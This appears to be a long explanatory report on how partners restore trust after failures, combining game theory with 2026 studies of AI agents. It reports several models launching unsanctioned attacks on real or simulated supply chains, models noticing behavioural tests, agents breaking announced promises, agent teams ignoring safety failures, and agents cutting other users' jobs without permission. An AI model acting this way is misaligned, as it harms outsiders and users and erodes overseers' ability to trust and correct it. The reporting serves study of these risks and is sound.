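Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's became worse. Some of the low figures may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its main stated reason for stopping was that an attack would be impractical, so it might go further where an attack was easier. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if it could have continued.

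The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a behavioural test in only 2 per cent of runs, compared with a much higher share for the newer Anthropic models. The newer models may have learned to respect outsiders, or they may have become better at recognising tests. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but only the first change would protect a maintainer from an agent that believed it was unobserved.

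GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the targets are real. The researchers nonetheless advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, a claim Mythos 5 had made about a real person.

### Changes to testing

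AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. In August it also said it was introducing monitoring that could block an out-of-scope action as it happened, and extra checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which AISI simulated everything outside the model. This protects outsiders completely, but the results are harder to trust when the model notices the simulation. A real connection restricted to a few approved sites would be a compromise, though someone would have to ensure that an agent could not misuse those sites.

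Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside body, unusually broad access to investigate the four earlier incidents. METR can see transcripts from beyond the periods when the incidents occurred and can question employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic set the initial term at eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, so the company could decline to continue an investigation that was going badly for it. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own test, so METR will be able to examine both organisations' explanations of what Mythos 5 did.

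## Repeated games in which partners make mistakes

After each of these incidents, the injured party had to decide how to treat a partner whose system might fail again. Game theorists study such decisions with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each of many rounds whether to cooperate or defect. The game dates from early 1950, when researchers persuaded colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

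Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) use these payoffs in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But two players who reason this way get 1 point each instead of 3. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects in one round may be punished in later ones.

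### How one mistake becomes a feud

The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It works well until a player makes a mistake. In the game below, both players use tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
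| 2 | Defect (by mistake) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B punishes A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A punishes B in return, and the two keep alternating. The players now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although neither wanted a feud and both are following their strategy correctly.

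Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting and get only 1 point each. Over a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and the average falls to 2.25 points.

### How much cooperation survives

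A short formula gives the long-run damage for any strategy that looks only at the partner's last move. Let *p* be the chance that a player cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and *q* the chance that it cooperates after the partner has defected. Suppose both players use the same strategy, and let *x* be the share of rounds in which each of them cooperates in the long run. The partner has just cooperated in a share *x* of rounds and has just defected in the rest, so:

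*x* = *p* × *x* + *q* × (1 − *x*)

Solving for *x* gives:

*x* = *q* ÷ (1 − *p* + *q*)

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a more general relation for two players with different strategies, which reduces to this formula when the strategies are the same.

The error rate is the chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability *p* = 0.99 after its partner cooperates and *q* = 0.01 after its partner defects. When two such players meet, the long-run share of rounds in which each cooperates is *x* = 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 50 per cent, so they do no better than if they had tossed a coin in every round.

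Long-run cooperation is also 50 per cent at any other error rate above zero, because a lower rate only delays the decline. If two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, cooperation falls to 75 per cent after about 34 rounds at an error rate of 1 per cent, and after about 3,500 rounds at an error rate of one in 10,000. Partners with very reliable systems could therefore use tit-for-tat for a long time before noticing the problem.

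A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, always answers cooperation with cooperation but lets some defections go unpunished. If it forgives a third of them and the error rate is 1 per cent, *p* is still 0.99, but *q* rises to about 0.337. Long-run cooperation is then 0.337 ÷ 0.347, or about 97 per cent. The formula gives these results for other error rates:

| Error rate | Tit-for-tat | Forgiving one defection in ten | Forgiving one defection in three |
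|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 97% |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 62% | 75% |

A little forgiveness shortens feuds considerably because it can end them at any point. When players forgive a third of defections, each defection has a two-in-three chance of provoking another, so one mistake causes an average of two further defections. When players forgive one in ten, the average is nine.

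Forgiveness by one side is nearly enough to sustain cooperation. An appendix to *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) gives the general formula for two different players. If a strict tit-for-tat player meets one that forgives a third of defections, and both err 1 per cent of the time, the strict player cooperates in about 94 per cent of rounds and the forgiving one in about 95 per cent. The forgiving player does slightly worse than its partner, but much better than it would if both kept retaliating.

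### How much forgiveness is safe

A partner can exploit a player that forgives every defection, so the player has to limit how often it forgives. Let *g* be the share of defections that it forgives. A partner that defects once on purpose gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner then cooperates again, it gets 3 points in the next round when the player forgives and 0 when the player retaliates, so its expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*). The partner has no net gain from defecting as long as this loss is at least 2, which means that *g* can be at most one third.

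The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Call the payoff for defecting alone *T*, for mutual cooperation *R*, for mutual defection *P*, and for cooperating alone *S*. A second condition rules out a partner that defects all the time, and the limit on *g* is whichever of the two is smaller:

1 − (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*)  or  (*R* − *P*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these come to one third and one half, so the limit is one third. This assumes a long relationship and rare mistakes.

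The formula is simpler when cooperating means giving up an amount *c* to give the partner a larger benefit *b*. Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis implies that the limit is then 1 − *c* ÷ *b*. If *b* is twice *c*, a player can forgive up to half of all defections, and if it is ten times *c*, up to 90 per cent. A player can forgive more in a more valuable relationship because the partner has more to lose.

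Mistakes lower the limit, because a player that makes them rewards its partner's good behaviour less reliably. With an error rate *e*, the limit becomes 1 − (*c* ÷ *b*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*). When the benefit is twice the cost, the limit is 50 per cent with no errors, 49 per cent with an error rate of 1 per cent, and 33 per cent with an error rate of 12.5 per cent. More frequent errors therefore lower the limit on forgiveness while increasing the need for it.

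It is less certain whether selfish players would learn to forgive. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who gradually adjusted their strategies to earn more. When everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting. When learning speeds varied widely, it settled close to the most generous safe strategy, because slow learners kept rewarding cooperation after the others had stopped. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly concludes that forgiveness fails when cooperation is not valuable enough or when exploiters already dominate.

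### Contrition, and agreeing who was wrong

Generous tit-for-tat relies on the injured player to restore cooperation, while contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues credit to Robert Sugden, relies on the player that made the mistake. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. Punishing a partner in bad standing does not count against the punisher. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

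Suppose A defects by mistake. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects as punishment. A does not retaliate, because it knows it was in the wrong. Both are now in good standing and return to cooperation. Over the two rounds, each player gets 5 points instead of the 6 it would have got without the mistake.

This strategy is hard to displace. Because mistakes can eventually produce any sequence of moves, a strategy is stable only if following it is the best choice after every possible sequence. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) proves that a modified tit-for-tat can meet this condition, so mistakes make stable cooperation possible. They don't guarantee it, because permanent defection can also meet the condition.

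In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generosity with contrition. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes, but contrition restored cooperation even more effectively with players that had.

Contrition fails if the players disagree about who was wrong. In the next example, based on one from Boerlijst and colleagues, both players use contrite tit-for-tat and neither defects by mistake, but in round 2 A wrongly believes that B defected.

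| Round | A's move | B's move | How A sees it | How B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | A punished B fairly | A defected without cause |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | B defected without cause | B punished A fairly |
| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | A punished B fairly | A defected without cause |

The feud is the same as under ordinary tit-for-tat, except that each player now believes it is in the right. Poland and Ukraine were in roughly this position after a missile hit Przewodów. They disagreed about whose missile it was, so any penalty would have seemed unprovoked to Ukraine. Joint investigations and shared records are useful partly because they give both sides the same account of what each owes the other.

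A strategy called Pavlov does not need such an account. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After one mistake or misunderstanding, both players defect for a round and then return to cooperation. But Pavlov does badly against a player that always defects, since it cooperates every other round. It also requires an injured ally to join in a round of mutual harm before cooperation resumes, which few governments could explain to their voters.

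### What people do when moves go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people handle such mistakes. At Harvard, 384 participants played for money against a series of anonymous partners. After each round, there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

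In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight; in others, it reversed one in 16 or none. Participants knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's, so in sessions with errors they could not be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

The experimenters measured leniency, which meant continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness, which meant returning to cooperation after starting to punish the partner. They defined forgiveness more narrowly than other researchers do.

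| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The leniency figure in the first row is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 17 per cent. Either way, participants were much more lenient when cooperation was worth at least twice its cost. They were also more lenient when they knew that mistakes happened. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and retaliated only after a second or third defection.

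An error rate of one in 16 did not significantly reduce cooperation, but one in eight did. In a simulation of 100 evolving players in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, cooperation declined more gradually, from 84 per cent without errors to 79 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent and 74 per cent at 10 per cent. At an error rate of 20 per cent, cooperation fell to 55 per cent, though that estimate is very uncertain. The threshold probably depends on the players and the payoffs, but both results suggest that cooperation can survive a modest error rate.

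When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, the highest-earning strategy that participants used was to retaliate only after a partner defected twice in a row. Someone who always defected could expect to earn about 29 per cent less, yet nearly a quarter of participants seem to have always defected. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most.

Despite the 50 per cent result, ordinary tit-for-tat earned only about 2 per cent less than the best strategy in the high-benefit sessions. A feud needs two strict players, but most of these participants were lenient, and the games were short. The experiment therefore supports patience, but it does not show that strict reciprocity is always disastrous.

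It also shows that players can exploit others' leniency. Defecting in the first round and being lenient afterwards would have earned slightly more than any strategy in common use, but hardly anyone tried it. Governments and companies with more time and more at stake might find such a strategy sooner.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that other researchers successfully repeated the study in 2016. But the participants were people playing for small sums, not governments or language models. They also had a great advantage over most injured partners because they knew the error rate.

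### Trust as less checking

In all of these games, players learn their partner's last move at no cost, but an intelligence agency has to pay people to check whether an ally's search terms are proper. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around this cost and defines trust as a decision to check less often.

In the model, each player gains 1 point per round of mutual cooperation and loses a quarter of a point whenever it checks its partner's move. Tit-for-tat checks every round. A trusting player starts the same way, but once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates and checks only one round in four. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat for good. The model also includes players that always cooperate, players that always defect, and exploiters that cooperate until they have earned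 trust and then defect. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

As the error rate rose, trusting players became less common and players that always defect became more common, but many trusting players remained at an error rate of 5 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting players raised cooperation most at error rates of about 2 or 3 per cent, and they still raised it at 10 per cent.

Trust helps partly because a player cannot retaliate against a mistake it does not see. Games in the model last 50 rounds on average. If a partner errs in 2 per cent of rounds, a trusting player has about a 79 per cent chance of seeing no mistake in the 47 rounds after trust is established, compared with 39 per cent for a tit-for-tat player.

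When trusting players checked only one round in 25, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in two games where players have less reason to exploit each other. Partners with a strong temptation to cheat should therefore check more often. This fits what happened at Bad Aibling, where the NSA had much to gain from improper search terms.

The model does not let players regain lost trust or adjust how often they check. A more important limitation is that an unseen mistake harms the trusting player for only one round, whereas with Canada's masking software, every further day of inattention exposed more people.

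### Unequal partners and crowded alliances

The two players in the standard game can hurt each other equally, but allies seldom can. Canada's CSE would not penalise partners that broke its privacy rules because it depended on their intelligence. An outsider might have mistaken this for forgiveness, which requires being in a position to retaliate and choosing not to.

The limit on forgiveness depends on how much the partner that might defect gains from the relationship, which makes inequality awkward. Suppose each partner gives up 4 units by behaving carefully, and cooperation is worth 40 to the weaker partner but only 5 to the stronger. The stronger partner can safely forgive up to 90 per cent of the weaker one's defections, but the weaker can safely forgive only 20 per cent of the stronger one's. In theory, then, the weaker partner should be stricter, although it has less power to be. This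 may be one reason the United States could be so gracious to Kuwait, which was under attack and relied on American protection.

Most alliances also have more than two members. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness*, modelled groups in which a player's experience with one partner can affect how it treats another. They put one player that always defected among 24 tit-for-tat players on a grid, with a 50 per cent chance of this spillover before each move. Cooperation eventually died out across the grid. When the 24 forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered much.

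Cooperation was more fragile in close-knit groups. In a group of 16 arranged in a ring, cooperators that forgave a third of defections did better than the defector as long as spillovers occurred no more than 85 per cent of the time. When everyone dealt with everyone else, the threshold fell to 41 per cent. This is a concern for alliances such as NATO, in which every member deals with every other. However, governments keep records and are less likely than people in a crowd to confuse one partner with another. A bad experience with one country's drones may still make them warier of all foreign drones.

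### When harms differ in size

A defection in the standard game always does the same amount of damage, but a mistake by an automated system can cause anything from a spam message to several deaths. If 99 mistakes in 100 each do one unit of damage and the other does 1,000, that one mistake accounts for 91 per cent of the total harm. A partner's forgiveness of dozens of small incidents is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to a large one. The Baltic states, for example, have been patient with Ukraine, but the incidents so far have done only minor damage.

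Forgiving a fixed share of defections also makes little sense when harms vary so much. A sensible partner would overlook a trivial error more readily than a fatal one, but it should not ignore small errors, because the same fault may cause both. One alternative is to treat every incident as evidence about what kind of partner the other side is. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* models players that do this across many games. They often recognise a selfish partner after a few encounters, even though the stakes keep changing. Real partners would find this harder because they rarely know what the other side could have gained.

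### Induced and faked errors

The standard model treats mistakes as random, but someone outside the partnership may cause them. Russia's jamming of Ukrainian drones is an example, whether or not Russia meant to send them into NATO countries. If both partners play tit-for-tat, an outsider needs to cause only one error to start an open-ended feud. If they forgive a third of defections, the same error leads to two further defections on average. Outsiders therefore gain less from interfering when partners are forgiving, so forgiveness is more attractive when partners share an enemy.

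Forgiveness cannot stop an enemy from attacking a partner's system again, and it may excuse a partner that could have built a more robust one. The injured partner can reasonably forgive the system's owner for being attacked and still expect the owner to prepare for the next attack.

A partner may also defect on purpose and call it a mistake, which the limit on forgiveness is meant to deter. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fake mistake gains 2 points. If the injured player forgives half of all defections, the expected punishment is only 1.5 points, so the faker still comes out ahead. If it forgives a third, the gain and the expected punishment cancel out. The injured player does not need to know which mistakes are real, as long as it stays within the limit.

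Apologies can help distinguish accidents from deliberate defections, but only if the partner apologising gives something up. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* varied the size of this sacrifice and found that forgiveness can survive if the apology is sincere. An apology that requires little sacrifice is as easy to make after a deliberate defection as after an accident. Ukraine gave up little by expressing regret. Opening flight records would have been more convincing, because Ukraine would have given up some secrecy. Even this test is imperfect, because an honest partner may have good military reasons to refuse access.

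### When a machine repeats its mistake

People who make a random slip usually get the next move right, but a faulty program may repeat its mistake every time the same situation arises, and identical copies of an AI system may all make the same mistake. The formula for long-run cooperation assumes that mistakes are independent, so it greatly overestimates cooperation with such systems.

Suppose a fault makes a partner's system defect in every round. A player that forgives a third of these defections averages two thirds of a point a round, while the partner averages two and a third. Forgiveness cannot restore cooperation, because the system will defect however the player responds. Retaliation doesn't fix the fault either, but it may persuade the partner to look for it.

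A second error soon after the first is therefore important evidence of a lasting fault. Suppose the injured partner is 90 per cent confident that errors are independent and occur 1 per cent of the time. It sees a 10 per cent chance that the first error came from a lasting fault, which would give the next action a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the next action does fail, the probability of a lasting fault rises from 10 to about 85 per cent. These starting figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them, because independent errors rarely happen twice in a row.

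This gives a different reason for retaliating only after two defections, as many of the Harvard participants did. They took a second defection as a sign of bad faith, but when the partner is using a machine, it may just as well be a sign of a fault that the owner has not found. It is then better to pause the affected activity and ask for a repair, while continuing to cooperate on everything else. Canada imposed roughly this response on itself when it suspended only the affected metadata.

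To tell a lasting fault from bad luck, a partner needs to know how similar the errors were. The drone entries into Estonia were too clustered to be independent accidents, but Ukraine holds most of the records that would show what they had in common.

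## How AI agents respond after a partner fails

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, people responded better to an apology than to a denial after a failure of competence, but not after a failure of integrity. In 2026, several research groups studied how AI agents built on large language models treat each other after something goes wrong. They measured whether agents retaliate, whether apologies help, and how long suspicion lasts. None of them directly repeated the human comparison by telling some agents that a failure was due to incompetence and others that it was due to bad faith.

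### How trust forms and breaks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often an agent paid to check a teammate's work. In the study's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape a room, and each can solve one part. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

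Three of the agents ran the same model. The fourth, called D, followed a script that set when it would be wrong. Chen gave each model ten runs of 11 games for each pattern of failures, and five runs in which D never failed. For comparison, Chen tested versions of each model that had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks when D is always right | Checks after D fails in game 1 | Share aimed at D without memory | Share aimed at D after the failure |
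|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The four more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less when teammate D proved reliable. After D failed early, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. In an alliance, the Claude models' approach would put members that had done nothing wrong under the same scrutiny as the one that failed.

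Chen concludes that a partner that fails in the first game earns much less trust than a reliable one. That fits most of the capable models but not Sonnet, which checked D no more often after a first-game failure than when D never failed. Established trust also fell when D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus went from 1.3 checks a game to 2.5, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9.

The agents aimed a larger share of their checks at D when its two failures came in a row. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. Chen takes this as a sign that the agents were not simply counting failures. Checking D more after consecutive failures may also be good judgment, since two errors in a row suggest a lasting fault. It is harder to defend how long the suspicion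 lasted. In games 9 to 11, Opus still aimed 55 per cent of its checks at D, after D had given at least six correct answers in a row.

Too much checking reduced survival. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever stopped checking, and 99 per cent of its agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. However, this game penalises every delay, whereas an intelligence agency that takes another day to check an ally's data may lose very little. Some checking must also continue for trust to be safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of AI developers and their users, found that safe systems became widely used only if occasional checks were practical for users and unsafe developers faced large enough penalties.

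### Retaliation and return in one run

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) made one of two cooperating agents betray the other to see how the betrayed agent would respond. Both agents ran Google's Gemini Pro. In each round, each agent chose a quantity and earned that quantity times (15 minus the two agents' combined quantity).

If both agents choose 5, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1. But when one agent chooses 3.75, the other earns the most by choosing 5.625, which gives it 31.6 and leaves its partner with 21.1.

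The agents started at a quantity of 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5 without exchanging messages. The researchers then set the partner's quantity, first to 5.625 and then to 2.5. The earnings below follow from the quantities the researchers report.

| Round | Partner's quantity | Agent's quantity | Partner earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 6, imposed betrayal | 5.625 | 5 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
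| 7, imposed "apology" | 2.5 | 3.75 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

The agent retaliated slightly more than self-interest justified. Its most profitable reply to 5.625 was about 4.69, which would have earned it 22.0 points and its partner 26.4. By choosing 5, it gave up about 0.1 points and reduced its partner's earnings by another 1.8.

The partner apologized only by lowering its quantity, without words, and this made up for most of the agent's loss. Over rounds 6 and 7, the agent earned only 1.6 points less than it would have from unbroken cooperation, while its partner earned 9.8 less. The agent immediately returned to 3.75, but the test can't show whether it would have done so if the apology hadn't reduced the partner's earnings.

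Yao and colleagues do not say how many times they ran this test. They describe the game as simultaneous but list the betrayal and the retaliation in the same round, as if the agent had seen its partner's move first. They also fitted an equation to the agent's choices, but the weights they report for round 7 do not satisfy it. The agent's instructions are a bigger concern. In a related game, the researchers told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. If the instructions here were similar, the agent may mostly have been following them.

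### Apologies with and without compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on words in *From Apology to Action*. They tested four models in a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalty points. In the standard version, two cooperators receive 2 penalty points each and two defectors receive 6 each. A lone defector receives none, while its partner receives 10.

The researchers told two agents running the same model what had supposedly just happened. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and chose its next move. Apologising carried no penalty in the first experiment, which produced 8,160 of the study's 8,640 game records.

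After defecting alone, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73 per cent of cases when it apologised and 41 per cent when it did not. After both agents had defected, Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, cooperated less often when it apologised (49 per cent of cases) than when it did not (94 per cent).

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting while their partner cooperated, and then almost always cooperated. Their partners cooperated less often, GPT-5.5's in 66 per cent of cases and Gemini's in 46 per cent, even though each partner was a copy of the same model.

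The second experiment let an apologising agent take over some of its partner's penalty. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which only the agent had defected. All four models apologised in every case.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average penalty taken over | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
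| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Gemini provides the best evidence that compensation helps, and its behaviour fits the run in which Gemini Pro resumed cooperating after its partner gave up earnings. Claude's results suggest the opposite. The agents chose whether to pay, so neither result shows what effect the payment had. The payment was also mostly symbolic, because the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties never counted.

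Some of Claude's failures look like confusion about the game. In several messages it proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. In one case it took over two penalty points and urged its partner to choose that option, and both then defected. A partner that saw only the moves might have concluded that Claude was acting in bad faith. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim to know whether such messages were mistakes or strategy.

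### Cheap words and exploitation

An agent that accepts free apologies is an attractive target for insincere ones. After an apology, GPT-5.5 cooperated 66 per cent of the time. Under the standard penalties, an insincere agent facing such a partner can expect a penalty of about 2.0 if it defects again and 4.7 if it keeps its word. Mistral cooperated only 21 per cent of the time, which raises the expected penalty for defecting again to about 4.7. Defecting is still the insincere agent's better option against a partner this sceptical, but its expected penalty is more than twice as high.

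That calculation is only an illustration, because every model in the apology study played against itself and the rates combine several versions of the game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed models in *When Agents Lie*, but they studied promises instead of apologies. They put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of six games, with 20 trials in each of 126 conditions. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted.

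Some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as non-binding. In mixed groups, this difference produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, and the losing models did not learn to protect themselves in that time. This is a problem for partners that use agents from different companies, because one agent may treat a promise as binding when the other does not.

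Broken promises did not always do harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents did not order what they had announced 98 per cent of the time, mostly because they announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. This left everyone better off than if they had all ordered expensive meals.

### Telling accident from intent

Agents can make some use of explanations. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes games in which random errors sometimes changed an agent's move. Agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time when they could not exchange messages, and 22 per cent of the time when they could. The messages gave information about what a partner intended to do next, which made it easier to recognise a single defection as an error.

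An agent without messages has to infer intent from the record. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let *P* be the agent's initial confidence that its partner means to cooperate throughout *h* rounds, and let *e* be the error rate. The agent should forgive *k* defections as long as:

*k* < ½ × [*h* + ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) ÷ ln((1 − *e*) ÷ *e*)]

An agent should forgive one defection in a single round if *P*, its confidence in its partner, is greater than 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of moves that go wrong by accident. A failure is therefore harder to accept as an accident when the partner's system is supposed to be more reliable. An agent that is 90 per cent confident in its partner should forgive the defection if one move in eight goes wrong, but not if only one in 100 does.

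The rule has a serious weakness because it considers only two kinds of partner, one that always means to cooperate and one that always means to defect. At the same 90 per cent confidence, with an error rate of one move in eight, it allows up to five defections in ten rounds, so a partner that deliberately defected in half the rounds would pass as friendly.

Shi and colleagues had better evidence of intent because they could read the agents' private plans. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had planned to do so in more than 90 per cent of cases. A real partner would not normally see such a plan, and even a written plan may not reveal what produced the behaviour. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning in the British test was a poor guide to why it attacked a real project.

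### When no agent takes responsibility

Trust can recover only if somebody notices the failure and tries to fix it. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

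In the main test, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

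The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they did find that it was failing to detect sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it left nobody responsible for the whole. Anthropic and AISI were in a similar position when each could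 point to a precaution the other had not taken.

The next table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the improvement remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement in share of cases caught | Improvement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
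| Team with group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the programmers and could change any part of the software. Naming one helped largely because it got an agent to test the whole system and repair it. The document seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious. Group chat may have helped, but having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

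These explanations are weaker outside the sepsis task. When agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A model's record on one task therefore poorly predicts how a team of its copies will handle another.

### Separate agents for separate users

All the agents in those teams worked for the same project. Partners usually have their own agents and aims, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to that. It compared one agent acting for everybody with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models, normally with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario.

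In one setting, the agents of four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not.

Some agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more overall than undisturbed runs of the same scenario. A user whose job was stopped or cut back would still have reason to complain, even when the group as a whole achieved more.

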